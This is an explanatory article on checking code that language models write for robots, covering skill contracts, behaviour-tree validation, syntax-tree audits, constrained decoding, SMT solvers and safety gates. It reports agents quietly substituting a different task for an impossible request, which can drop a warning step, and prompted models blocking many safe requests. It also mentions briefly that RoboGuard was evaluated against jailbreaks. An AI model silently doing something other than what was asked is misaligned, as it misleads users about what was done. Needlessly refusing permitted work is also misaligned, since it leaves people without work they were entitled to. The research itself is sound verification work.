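In addition, gpt-4o read the map from an unrelated interface. A checker could detect this if the specification stated the type of message the map must come from, but an implementation-independent capability would not normally name a ROS 2 message. The robot's documentation would have to link the abstract output to the actual topic.

Moving the arm to a point failed for a similar reason. The prompt did not contain the robot-specific names that the program needed. o3-mini wrote the correct logic with the wrong names, and the skill worked after the team changed three lines. gpt-4o left placeholders where important code should have been, so its program failed when it ran. Vieira da Silva and colleagues find it noteworthy that the model left out unknown logic instead of inventing it. This is the better way for robot code to fail, because a gap is easier to find than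 a plausible invention such as the 0.5.

Both models also used interfaces that the search had not returned. Collision avoidance needed three interfaces, and the one for sensor data was not among the four results, but both models used it correctly, probably because they had learned it in training. In the mapping skill, a motion interface probably came from the worked examples. These additions helped the programs work, but they also show that the retrieved documents do not limit what the code can reach, since a model can write to any topic it can name, even one unrelated to the skill.

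### A contract that no tool checked

The capability in LLMCap2Skill shaped the prompt and, through it, the basic structure of the code, but no tool then tested the code against the capability. People found the faults by reading the programs and running them in simulation, and Vieira da Silva and colleagues leave formal verification to future work. Their results are good evidence that a model can turn a capability and a paragraph of instructions into a well-formed skill. However, they did not generate the same skills without the capability, so it is unclear how much it added to the user's text and the examples.

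A later system from another group, described in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), closes part of this gap. It also starts from an ontology that lists each skill's preconditions and expected effects. A large language model writes the skill's code, and the system runs it on a reference robot, such as a Panda arm. The system stores the code only if the testable preconditions hold and the observed result matches the expected effects. At deployment, a small model adapts the stored code to a different robot.

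In simulated tasks that combined several skills, the system succeeded in 72.5% of runs with this validation and 62.5% without it. The comparison measures completed tasks, not how many faulty skills the validation caught or missed. A pass applies only to the reference robot and the situations tested. The small model edits the code afterwards, so the version that runs on the new robot differs slightly from the one that passed.

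Choi and colleagues also provide some of the evidence missing from the LLMCap2Skill study on how much a specification helps. Their ontology records which functions each robot offers and which can substitute for one another, so the system can identify which calls in the code to replace. The system succeeded in 83.3% of runs with the ontology, 58.3% when it relied on the similarity of function names instead, and 21.7% with neither. LLMCap2Skill also selects interfaces by similarity, but it compares descriptions rather than names and writes new code rather than adapting old code. The comparison therefore doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that explicit relations between capabilities and interfaces would be worth the effort of specifying them.

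Interfaces can be used to check generated code as well as to inform the model. *SemaPLC* (2026) generates code for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run most factory machines. Like LLMCap2Skill, it retrieves the interfaces relevant to a request. It then compiles each candidate program against the declared variables, types and function blocks, and repairs names that the compiler cannot find. This kind of compiler rejects calls to functions that do not exist and values of the wrong type. It would still accept the fixed distance of 0.5, because a constant is legal code, and a mapping program that ignores obstacles.

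Vieira da Silva's group does not appear to have repeated its test with newer models. Its June 2025 paper on the Model Context Protocol, described in the previous section, cites LLMCap2Skill and proposes a further step, in which a model could detect a missing function during a task, write the code for it, register it as a new tool and call it immediately. The group did not test this idea. Calling the code immediately would remove the pause between writing and running it, when the group had found the wrong angle and the missing stop, so the checks would have to find such faults without a person.

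## Restricting code to permitted skills, parameters and structures

A closed list is the simplest contract that software can enforce without a person. It names the skills a program may call, the type of each parameter, and the control structures, such as loops and branches, that may connect the calls. A checker rejects everything else. A complete list is practical for most of the systems below because engineers have already written the skills and the model only combines them, whereas in LLMCap2Skill the model wrote the code inside a skill.

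### Programs written as data

A checker has the least to do when the program is a list of calls in a data format. In *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026), a language model writes programs for a simulated robot arm in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The system starts with five functions, which get information, move to an object, move to a position, grasp and release. A simplified program might look like this:

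```json
[{"function": "move_to_object", "arguments": {"object": "peach"}},
 {"function": "grasp_object",   "arguments": {"object": "peach"}}]
```

One language model writes the program in JSON, and a second judges whether it does what the user asked. A validator then checks the program against a schema that lists the functions and their parameters. The JSON must be well formed, every function must exist, no required parameter can be missing and the arguments must be valid. If either check fails, the first model revises the program. After five unsuccessful rounds, the system reports an error and runs nothing.

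SkillComposer also looks for sequences of calls that recur in accepted programs and turns them into new functions, such as `hand_object_to_user`. Each new function consists only of calls to the original five, and the system expands it back into those calls before execution. The model can therefore use more functions without adding to the robot's set of actions.

For requests with several steps that involve a person, such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, the model alone succeeded in 2% of runs, and its programs averaged 1.5 calls. With both checks, it succeeded in 98% of runs and averaged 10.4 calls. A schema cannot detect missing calls, because a program that only grasps the peach is still valid. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the second model, although Woods and Seifi did not test the validator separately.

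### Behaviour trees checked by the robot

A fixed list of calls is too rigid for a robot that has to react to what it finds, so many robots run behaviour trees instead. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick passes from the root of the tree down to its leaves, which carry out skills or test conditions. Each node reports success, failure or "running" to the node above it. A sequence node runs its children in order and stops when one fails. A selector node tries its children in order until one succeeds, so the robot can search the pantry first and the fridge only if the pantry is empty.

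Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, write the task of producing such a tree as

T = S(L, C), with C = (K, O, R)

where S is the method that turns the user's instruction L and the contract C into a tree T. K is the skill library, with the name, parameters and meaning of each skill. O is the set of permitted operators, such as sequence and selector. R is an optional set of templates for common patterns, such as searching several places for an object and picking it up where it turns up.

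The robot provides this contract through an MCP server. A coding agent asks the server for the skills, the operators, the templates and the names of known objects and places, then writes a tree and submits it to the same server. Before the robot moves, its software verifies that the tree parses, that it uses only operators from O, that every leaf names a skill in K, and that the parameters have the right types. If the tree fails, the agent receives a specific error message and can try again, up to five times. The check does not depend on the agent following its prompt. The templates are only advice, so a tree that doesn't follow them can still pass.

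Salfity and colleagues tested the method on 110 simulated household tasks, including 60 core tasks and 50 that varied the wording of the instructions. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, each with and without templates. They counted how many trees passed the check at the first attempt and how many tasks the robot completed.

| Model | Templates | Core tasks: valid at first attempt | Core tasks: completed | Reworded tasks: valid at first attempt | Reworded tasks: completed |
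|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 59 of 60 | 56 | 49 of 50 | 45 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 60 of 60 | 58 | 50 of 50 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 51 of 60 | 30 | 46 of 50 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 54 of 60 | 50 | 45 of 50 | 41 |

Without templates, Gemma's first tree was valid in 51 of the 60 core tasks, and error messages helped it produce a valid tree in four more. But the robot completed only 30 tasks, so 25 of the 55 accepted trees failed. Twenty-two of those runs ended in a failure, a timeout or an error, and the other three ran to the end without achieving the goal. Over all 440 simulated runs, the robot accepted 426 trees, and 73 of those failed.

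One logical error that Salfity and colleagues mention is trying to grasp an object while already holding another. As an illustration, suppose that a user asks a robot with one gripper to bring bread and milk to the table, and the model writes this sequence:

navigate(pantry) → pick(bread) → navigate(fridge) → pick(milk) → navigate(table)

The second `pick` fails because the gripper is full, even though the skills exist, the parameters have the right types, and a sequence is a permitted operator. To catch this before the run, the contract must include the precondition "the gripper is empty", and a checker must determine from the earlier steps whether it holds. The next section describes methods for doing this.

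Without templates, Gemma failed mostly on tasks that involved searching. It completed none of the 12 tasks that required searching two places and putting the object somewhere else, but completed seven of them with templates. The check was equally strict in both conditions, so the templates helped by giving the model a correct structure to copy. They also made some results worse. Sonnet completed all 12 simple pick-and-place tasks without templates but 10 with them, and Gemma never produced a valid tree for nine of the 110 tasks with templates, compared with five without.

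The physical test used 14 tasks on a wheeled Husarion Panther, whose precompiled navigation software the agent could not read. The tasks ranged from driving to the kitchen entrance to patrolling a hallway and turning to face anyone who appeared. Over 56 runs, 53 trees were valid at the first attempt and the other three after a correction. People watched the robot and scored its behaviour. Without templates, Sonnet scored 14 out of 14 and Gemma 13.5, and both scored somewhat lower with them. The scorers deducted half a point for small deviations, such as spinning continuously when instructed to pan back and forth. The check did not catch this because spinning is a permitted skill. The results were better than those in simulation, perhaps partly because this robot had no arm and could not make grasping errors.

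### Requests outside the contract

A user can also ask for something that no permitted skill can do. Salfity and colleagues gave the agent ten such requests, which needed abilities like speaking, counting objects or continuously following someone. The right response was to write no tree. In simulation, Sonnet refused seven of the ten and Gemma five. On the physical robot, both refused seven.

In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For "call the elevator", for example, the agent combined driving with waiting. The robot's check accepts such a tree because it compares the tree with the contract, not with the request. The closed list restricts the robot to permitted actions, but the robot still does something the user did not ask for.

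This could be dangerous when the missing step protects someone. Suppose a user tells a robot that has no speech skill to warn the people in an aisle and then drive through it. A tree that waits for ten seconds and then drives would pass. With a refusal, the user would at least know that the warning was impossible.

The remaining errors were less worrying. Gemma once wrote a tree with objects and places that did not exist in the simulated world. Checking the tree against the list of known names can catch this error. When asked to find out a person's name, the agent replied as if it were in a chat.

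Salfity and colleagues suspect that refusals were more common on the physical robot because it had fewer skills to improvise with. If so, adding skills to a contract could make substitutions more frequent, though ten requests are too few to establish this. They suggest further checks on the user's intent. One option is request screening, which means deciding whether to accept, refuse or query a request before the agent writes any code. Another is to have the agent describe the finished tree in ordinary language so the user can notice the missing step. Their architecture allows such a summary, but they did not test it.

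### Inspecting the syntax tree

Some tasks need calculations that are awkward to express as a behaviour tree, so the model may write ordinary Python for them. A checker can parse this code into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure in which each assignment, call, loop and operator is a separate node. This is more precise than searching the text for forbidden words, because the checker can distinguish a call to `exec` from the same word in a comment. It can also read a fixed argument, as in `drill(depth=40)`, and compare it with a limit. But in `drill(depth=d)`, the tree contains only the name `d`, so the checker needs another method to determine what values `d` can take.

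*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies 29 checks of this kind to controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a slab passes between rollers until it is thin enough. Each controller is a Python function, written by a language model, that takes the state of the slab and chooses the next reduction in thickness, the waiting time and the rolling speed. The function also takes an "action mask" that marks which choices are physically possible at that moment.

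| Category | Checks | Faults they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4 | Wrong function signature, missing returns, global state, class definitions |
| Security | 6 | Imports, `exec` and `eval`, file access, names with double underscores, forbidden modules |
| Action mask | 3 | Code that ignores the mask or has no fallback when it blocks a choice |
| Output bounds | 3 | Values outside the permitted ranges |
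| Division | 2 | Possible division by zero and invalid numbers |
| Inputs | 4 | Code that ignores important measurements, such as the rolling force |
| Return paths | 3 | Dead paths, results of the wrong length, no fallback |
| Control logic | 4 | Constant outputs, or a controller that ignores the slab's thickness |

The team audited 174 controllers with these checks and several other methods. They found no faults that they classed as errors, but they found many warnings. For example, 45% of the controllers divided without guarding against zero. In the run that produced the best controller, the structural check found one program that kept data in a global variable, where it could carry over between calls. Siboni and colleagues report that programs from other runs stored data on the function itself or used double-underscore names, but they don't give a count.

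Some warnings were false alarms. The security check did not recognise names inside helper functions, so it flagged nearly every program in that run after the model began using them. Warnings were also a poor guide to quality. Across all 174 controllers, the better ones had slightly more warnings because their code was longer. The audit's test inputs also did not match the simulator's rules about permitted actions, so it wrongly reported violations in 22 controllers until the team fixed it.

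The lack of errors does little to show how many faults the checks would miss. The controllers had already run in a restricted environment that allowed only two Python modules and forced every output into range, so few serious faults were left to find.

The team found one important failure that the audit had missed. In a simulation outside the usual range, the best controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. It reached 5.400015 mm, with 3.400015 mm still to remove, but the mask allowed at most 3.4 mm in one pass. Because the remainder slightly exceeded this limit, the code skipped its finishing step and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab did not change and the controller repeated this output until the episode ended. The controller failed to finish in 5 of 42 such scenarios. Its code used only permitted operations and its outputs were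 in range, but no rule in the audit required it to make progress. Siboni and colleagues propose requiring the controller to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass.

### A small language with its own compiler

Python offers so many ways to reach files, networks and hidden attributes that a list of forbidden constructs is hard to complete. An engineer can avoid the problem by giving the model a small language that cannot express forbidden actions. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) describes a language with a keyword for each robot skill. A compiler checks the syntax and translates the program into Python that calls the robot's control functions.

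Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, go further with a system called VeBot. A program in its robot control language might look like this:

```
slam;
goto 1, 4, 90;
list = get_objects;
if "bottle" in list:
    grasp "bottle";
```

The command `slam` starts the software that maps the surroundings and locates the robot. The numbers after `goto` are two coordinates and a direction. VeBot's compiler examines the program in three stages:

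| Stage | What the compiler checks | Example it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Whether the characters form valid words and numbers | `1var = 10;` (a name cannot start with a digit) |
| Syntactic | Whether the words form valid statements | `forward 10, 5;` (one number too many) |
| Semantic | Whether variables exist, arguments have the right type and range, and required earlier commands are present | `goto` without an earlier `slam` |

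The last example is a transition constraint, so a compiler can enforce some ordering rules as well as vocabulary. VeBot's compiler checks this by reading the statements from top to bottom, so it might accept a program in which `slam` is inside an `if` branch that never runs.

The compiler checks the whole program and then returns every error to the model, with its line number, the faulty code and the cause. Once the program passes, a second checker examines each section shortly before the robot runs it, using the latest map to look for collisions and objects out of reach. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot first drives to the nearest known reachable point, updates the map and repeats the check.

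On 35 simulated household tasks, VeBot succeeded in more than 88% with each of five language models, while three Python-based methods stayed below 60%. On 15 tasks with a physical robot, the smallest model, Qwen-8B, completed 12 with VeBot and three with unchecked Python. GPT-4o completed 14 with VeBot, six with unchecked Python, and eight with the best alternative, in which the model wrote its own assertions and received Python's error messages.

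These figures overstate what the compiler alone achieves. VeBot had up to five attempts per task, while unchecked Python had one. Two of the Python methods also had five attempts, but VeBot differed from them in its language, error messages and collision checks. Nie and colleagues also counted a task as successful if the code ran without program errors or runtime failures, so a program that fetched the wrong bottle without errors would count as a success.

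Another disadvantage of a new language is that the model was trained on little or no code in it. Tagliaferro, Lestingi and Rossi (2026), in *Preliminary Study of DSL Code Generation for Robotics with LLMs*, asked Llama 2 7B, a small model, to write 60 programs in LIrAs, a language for tasks that people and robots share. LIrAs uses numbered steps to make one participant wait for another, and the model never used them correctly for this purpose. Its programs improved when the prompt contained one or two examples. Llama 2 7B is very old, so current models would probably do much better. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) deals with the same shortage of training data by giving the model documentation and guidelines from experts. VeBot's language borrows its conditions and loops from Python, which may be one reason even an 8-billion-parameter model could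 use it.

### Limiting the model while it writes

A compiler has to wait for a finished program. Grammar-constrained decoding applies the rules during writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the grammar and rescales the rest:

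p′(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · V(x₍≤ₜ₎)

Here p is the model's own probability for the token xₜ given the text so far, and V is 1 if some continuation would make the text valid and 0 otherwise. A completed output is grammatical, so it needs no retry.

The decoder needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies that host models often restrict. In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026) apply their grammar after generation instead. Their system translated 32 of 66 test commands exactly as the reference did. Another 18 translations were well formed but differed from the reference, and the remaining 16 were empty commands. An empty command is usually safe because it leaves a stationary robot stationary.

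Enforcing a grammar while a model writes code can make the content worse. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) trained small models to write behaviour trees that handle objects in a safe order. When they enforced the full grammar at every token, the trees compiled but were more often wrong. Their explanation is that the grammar rules out tokens the model would otherwise choose and forces it to use valid ones that don't fit its plan. Forcing only the opening tag worked better.

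Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, measured how large this effect can be. They had Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, plan 342 simulated household tasks:

| Restriction on the model | Plans that ran to the end | Plans that achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Grammar only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Grammar, preconditions, order and goal | 97.7% | 90.4% |

With the grammar alone, the model tended to produce the shortest valid plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. Judged only by how many plans ran, the grammar would have appeared to give a fourfold improvement.

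The full method replaces V with an estimate of the probability that the finished plan will satisfy every rule. A token that rules out any valid plan still gets zero weight, and a token that leaves many good continuations gets more. To estimate this, the decoder tracks the grammar after each token and the state of the world, such as whether the dishwasher is open, after each action. For a typical task, tracking both in one automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, would take about 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. Using two linked automata reduces this to about 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

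Much of the success comes from the rules. A simple search through the permitted plans, with no language model, achieved the goal in 83.8% of tasks. The rules include the goal, so a plan cannot end before reaching it. For most everyday requests, however, nobody has written the goal in a form that a decoder can use.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also ran three tasks on a real arm, 20 times each. All 60 plans satisfied their preconditions, and the arm completed 51 of them. The failures came from the camera system and grasping. Without restrictions, the same model produced three valid plans, and the arm completed two.

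The guarantee covers only the rules in the automaton and the robot's estimate of its state. If the camera system wrongly identifies a closed container as open, the decoder will allow a plan to put something into it. Rules can also be too strict. On another benchmark, the team's rules about what can be done with each object rejected 17% of the correct reference plans. A finite automaton also cannot do arbitrary arithmetic with continuous quantities, so it could not, for example, check whether travelling a given distance in a given time would exceed a robot's speed limit.

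## Checking preconditions and limits with symbolic execution

An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Unlike a finite automaton, it can do arithmetic with continuous quantities. A checker obtains the conditions from code by symbolic execution, which means stepping through the program with logical descriptions of the state in place of concrete values. After the line `v = d / t`, for example, the checker records the equation v = d/t without needing values for d and t. The same method can determine which depths the program could pass to `drill(depth=d)`, or whether the gripper will be empty when the program tells the robot to pick something up.

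### Three programs for one request

The earlier contract for moving forward limits the speed to 1.0 m/s and requires the robot to stop within 0.05 m of the requested distance d. Suppose that a caller asks for d = 6 m in t = 4 s, which needs an average of 1.5 m/s. A strict checker would refuse the call. But an engineer may prefer to let the robot arrive late, as Vieira da Silva's team did for their skill, so that t is only a preference. A language model might then write any of these programs:

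```python
# Program A
v = d / t
drive(v, t)

# Program B
v = min(d / t, 1.0)
drive(v, t)

# Program C
v = min(d / t, 1.0)
drive(v, d / v)
```

The function `drive(v, T)` moves the robot at speed v for T seconds. For simplicity, we assume that the robot accelerates and stops instantly, so it covers the distance s = v·T.

The checker searches for a violation. It combines the program's equations with the negation of the contract, which is that the speed is too high or the distance is wrong. For program A, the query looks like this in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers:

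```
(declare-const v Real)
(declare-const T Real)
(declare-const s Real)
(assert (= v (/ 6.0 4.0)))
(assert (= T 4.0))
(assert (= s (* v T)))
(assert (or (> v 1.0) (< s 5.95) (> s 6.05)))
(check-sat)
```

Z3, a widely used solver, answers "sat" if some values satisfy every line, which means that a violation is possible. It can also print these values, known as a counterexample. The answer "unsat" means that no violation exists. Only the lines for v and T differ between the three queries (`ite` means "if, then, else"):

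| Program | Line for v | Line for T | Answer | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `(= v (/ 6.0 4.0))` | `(= T 4.0)` | sat | v = 1.5, s = 6: too fast |
| B | `(= v (ite (> (/ 6.0 4.0) 1.0) 1.0 (/ 6.0 4.0)))` | `(= T 4.0)` | sat | v = 1, s = 4: stops 2 m short |
| C | Same as B | `(= T (/ 6.0 v))` | unsat | None |

With fixed numbers, a calculator could do the same check. The solver is more useful when d and t are unknown and the query contains only the preconditions d > 0 and t > 0. Program C then has two paths. If d/t is above 1, the robot drives at 1 m/s for d seconds and covers d metres. Otherwise, it drives at d/t for t seconds and also covers d metres. Neither path can break the contract, so the "unsat" result holds for every positive distance and time, which no number of test drives could show.

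The translation into logic can hide a crash. Suppose the precondition allowed d = 0. Program C would compute v = 0 and then divide by it, and Python would stop with an error. In SMT-LIB, however, 0/0 can be any number. Multiplying it by v still gives a distance of 0, so the solver would return "unsat" for a program that crashes. A checker therefore needs a separate condition that no divisor is zero. Solvers can also return "unknown", for example when a query multiplies unknown quantities, and a checker that treated this as a pass would accept programs it had not verified.

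### From counterexample to repair

The counterexample for program B can go back to the language model as an error message: "With d = 6 and t = 4, the robot drives at 1.0 m/s for 4 s and stops after 4.0 m. The contract requires 5.95 to 6.05 m."

This level of detail can matter a great deal. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested its effect on answers to questions about which actions a set of requirements obliges a machine to take. Z3 checked each answer, and the model could revise the wrong ones. Without feedback, 55.4% of the final answers were correct. A bare rejection message raised this to 58.5%, a list of the violated requirements to 80.0%, and the list plus a counterexample to 98.5%. The test did not involve robot code, but repairing program B similarly requires a model to locate the error in its reasoning.

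A repair can also introduce a new fault. A model told only that program A drives too fast might well cap the speed and produce program B. So the checker has to test the program against the whole contract again after every change.

Some requests have no correct program. If the engineer made four seconds a hard limit, the model could revise its code forever without success. The checker can detect this by leaving v and T free and querying whether any values satisfy 0 ≤ v ≤ 1, 0 ≤ T ≤ 4 and v·T ≥ 5.95. The largest possible product is 4, so the solver returns "unsat". The system should then refuse the request or offer the user a later arrival.

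### Stepping through a plan

Many preconditions involve no arithmetic. In the earlier example of fetching bread and milk, a robot with one gripper picked up the bread and then failed to pick up the milk. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) catches this kind of error with about 250 lines of Python and no solver. Its checker records where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on. Every action has a precondition and an effect on this record. For example, "pick" requires an empty gripper and fills it. The checker goes through the plan one action at a time. At the first violation, it returns the step and the reason to the language model, which rewrites the rest of that part of the plan.

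Bui and colleagues tested the checker on simulated household tasks with five open-weight models. It increased the share of steps that the simulator could carry out for every planning method. The increase was 11 percentage points for a planner with no other checks and 2 points for the team's own method, which already used the rules while planning. The simulator determined whether each step could be carried out, so this measure was independent of the checker. Checking a plan took 0.008 milliseconds. The team did not rely on the simulator's tests of whether the robot achieved the goal, because one of them accepted only 8% of the reference plans.

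A plan can satisfy every precondition and still produce a bad result. *SIMMER* (2026) executes cooking plans in a simulated kitchen, then inspects the ingredients after the last step. If any are contaminated or still raw, it records the failure as latent, because each action was possible. To catch such a failure, a contract needs a condition on the final state or one that must hold throughout the plan.

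### SafeGate's Task Safety Contract

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, assemble a separate contract for each request from the hazards it involves. Their system, SafeGate, has six stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis | A language model lists hazards and missing information, using the command, the scene and a profile of the user |
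| 2. Binding | SafeGate matches each hazard with a template from a library |
| 3. Decision gate | Fixed rules authorise, reject or defer the request |
| 4. Contract compilation | SafeGate fills in the templates and combines them into a contract |
| 5. Plan verification | A checker steps through the robot's plan and tests it against the contract, using Z3 |
| 6. Runtime monitoring | A monitor halts the robot if a condition fails |

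The gate rejects a request if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person. It defers if a hazard has no template, if important information is missing, or if the model's assessment of a serious hazard is uncertain. Otherwise it authorises the request. The gate always gives the same decision for the same hazard report, but the report comes from a language model and can vary or be wrong.

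A Task Safety Contract is a triple C = (I, G, A), where I is a set of invariants, G is a set of guards (preconditions for particular kinds of action), and A is a set of abort conditions (descriptions of danger that must never become true). In an invented example, someone asks the robot to take hot coffee to another room. The template for hot liquids might contain the invariant "the robot holds `object` only if `object` is sealed", and compilation replaces `object` with the coffee cup. The contract might also have a guard on putting the cup down ("no child is next to the table") and an abort condition ("a person is within 30 centimetres of the robot while it holds the cup").

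The planner receives the contract in ordinary language and writes a plan, a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_L. Symbolic execution turns this plan into a sequence of states s₀, …, s_L. These record the positions and properties of objects, the robot's location, what it is holding, its distance to people, and whether doors are open and devices switched on. The plan passes if it meets three conditions:

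1. ∀i, ∀φ ∈ I: sᵢ ⊨ φ
2. ∀i, ∀g ∈ G: type(aᵢ) = act(g) ⟹ sᵢ₋₁ ⊨ g
3. ∀i, ∀α ∈ A: sᵢ ⊭ α

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and act(g) is the kind of action that guard g applies to. Every state must satisfy every invariant, the state just before an action must satisfy the guards for that action, and no state may satisfy an abort condition. In this check, an abort condition "α" has the same effect as an invariant "not α". They differ only during the run, when the monitor tests abort conditions before each action as well as after it.

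If the plan fails, the planner receives the step, the action and the violated condition, and can try again. After a fixed number of failures, SafeGate rejects the request. If a compiled condition uses a term missing from SafeGate's vocabulary, SafeGate only issues a warning.

The contract has no postconditions, so a plan that does nothing passes as long as the initial state is safe. Program B, which obeys the speed limit but stops two metres short, would also pass. The check also covers only the states between actions, so a plan could pass even if the robot brushes past a person on its way to the kitchen, as long as nobody is near its starting point or destination.

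### What the 230 requests measured

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 written requests for a robot, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 safe and the rest ambiguous. They compared it with two existing safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models given a single prompt to authorise, reject or defer.

| System | Unsafe requests authorised (of 100) | Safe requests authorised (of 83) | Ambiguous requests deferred |
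|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 | 28% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0 | 43 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0 | 10 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 71 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 | Cannot defer |

These figures describe only request screening, because the benchmark covered only stages 1 to 3. SafeGate wrote no contracts and checked no plans in the benchmark, so the results provide no evidence about the three conditions above. Even for screening, zero errors in 100 requests is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

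A further test used 30 hazardous scenarios in a simulated home. SafeGate blocked all 30, whereas RoboGuard authorised 28. Because SafeGate let nothing through, its contract stages again had no plans to check, and a system that refused everything would have scored the same. The contract stages did run on a real robot, but Obi and colleagues describe those results only qualitatively, calling the invariants "a useful runtime shield". They don't report how many unsafe plans the check caught or missed, or how many safe plans it rejected.

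The same team wrote the first version of the template library and contributed the benchmark, so their templates may fit the test requests better than requests made in other people's homes. For a hazard outside the library, SafeGate prompts the user to create a new template. This is cautious, but a user who asks for a bottle from the fridge may have to write a safety rule first.

The comparison with SELP and RoboGuard is not entirely fair, because neither was designed to screen requests. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counts a plan as safe if it obeys the constraints in the user's own command, such as visiting the green room before the yellow one. In its tests, 95.2% of the drone plans met this standard. A request to hand a knife to a toddler contains no such constraint, so SELP has nothing to enforce. Obi and colleagues themselves note that SELP assumes the request is safe. They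 also ran it with GPT-4o, whereas the original used Llama models fine-tuned for the task. Without fine-tuning the planner, SELP's rate fell to 77.8%.

RoboGuard checks a robot's plans against general safety rules. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) evaluated it mainly on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. RoboGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 92.3% to 2.3% and blocked no safe tasks. In Obi and colleagues' benchmark, it had to judge the wording of a request before any plan existed. The 26 and 39 unsafe authorisations therefore show that plan checkers are poor at screening requests, but they do not show that plan checkers are poor at checking plans.

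The prompted language models are a fairer comparison, since they had the same three options as SafeGate. They also authorised no unsafe requests, but GPT-4o blocked 40 safe ones and Gemini 73, while SafeGate blocked only 6. However, GPT-4o asked for more information on 91% of the ambiguous requests, and SafeGate did so on only 28%. Both language models are old, and a newer one with a prompt that discourages needless questions might close much of the gap.

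### When the model writes the specification

SafeGate depends on templates written by people. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead has the language model write a specification for each task. Its system, NeSyRo, gives the model the instruction, the robot's observations, and a list of skills with their preconditions and effects. The model first writes the task's goals and constraints as a specification, then writes a Python program. Z3 checks the program against the specification and returns errors, such as a wrong parameter, until the program passes.

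NeSyRo then examines each skill call f in order and computes a confidence score:

NeSyConf(f) = CSC(f) × LC(f)

LC, the logic confidence, is 1 if a conventional planner can find a plan that includes the call, given what the robot has observed, and 0 otherwise. CSC, the common-sense confidence, ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects the probability that a small language model assigns to the call in the current situation. If the score is below a threshold, the model writes a short program called a probe to obtain the missing information. The probe goes through the same checks before it runs, and may need further probes.

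In one trial, the robot had to put a die into a drawer in a dark room. The original program would have used the middle drawer. The robot first turned on the light, then tested the drawers and found the middle one locked, so the model switched to the top drawer. Another test revealed rubbish inside that drawer, and the model added code to remove it first.

Ahn and colleagues compared the system with ordinary *Code as Policies* in simulation, using GPT-4o-mini to write the code. They also tested a version with the solver check but no probes, and one in which a language model reviewed the code. The success rates below are averages over the four types of task in the paper:

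| Method | Some information missing | All information available |
|---|---|---|
| *Code as Policies* | 23.3% | 72.5% |
| With the solver check | 25.4% | 78.8% |
| With a language model as reviewer | 33.8% | 85.0% |
| NeSyRo | 62.9% | 86.3% |

With information missing, the solver alone added about two percentage points, which could easily be chance because each setting had only ten randomised trials. The model writes the specification and the program from the same observations, so if it wrongly assumes that a drawer is unlocked, both contain the mistake and the solver finds no conflict. Most of NeSyRo's improvement came from having the robot look for the missing information. Removing either factor from the score also lowered success in the two settings with a fixed amount of missing information, from 61.9% to 44.3% without the logic confidence and to 37.1% without the common-sense confidence.

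Using a stronger model helped about as much as adding the whole NeSyRo framework. On long tasks with missing information, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 10% of trials alone and 45% with NeSyRo. The stronger model, o3, succeeded in 45% alone and 75% with NeSyRo. So the checks still helped the stronger model, although o3 is now old.

In Ahn and colleagues' tests on a real arm with some information missing, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials and *Code as Policies* in 10.6%. NeSyRo took 7 irreversible actions, compared with 53 for *Code as Policies*. With all information available, NeSyRo still succeeded in only 68.8% of trials and took 6 irreversible actions. In tasks that required switching on a light, it succeeded in just 20% of trials with or without full information, mainly because the arm could not press the switch accurately enough, a problem that reasoning about the code cannot fix.

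### Loops and library calls

Programs A, B and C have at most two paths each, but a program with a loop can have infinitely many, one for each number of repetitions. A checker can unroll the loop up to a maximum number of passes, but "unsat" then covers only runs up to that length, as *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) notes for checks of this kind. If a robot drives in steps of 0.1 m until it sees an apple and the checker examines 50 steps, the result does not cover what happens after the first five metres.

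A loop invariant can cover every repetition. This is a condition that holds before the loop and that each pass preserves. Take this program, which drives a distance d in short steps:

```python
x = 0
while x < d:
    step = min(0.1, d - x)
    move(step)
    x = x + step
```

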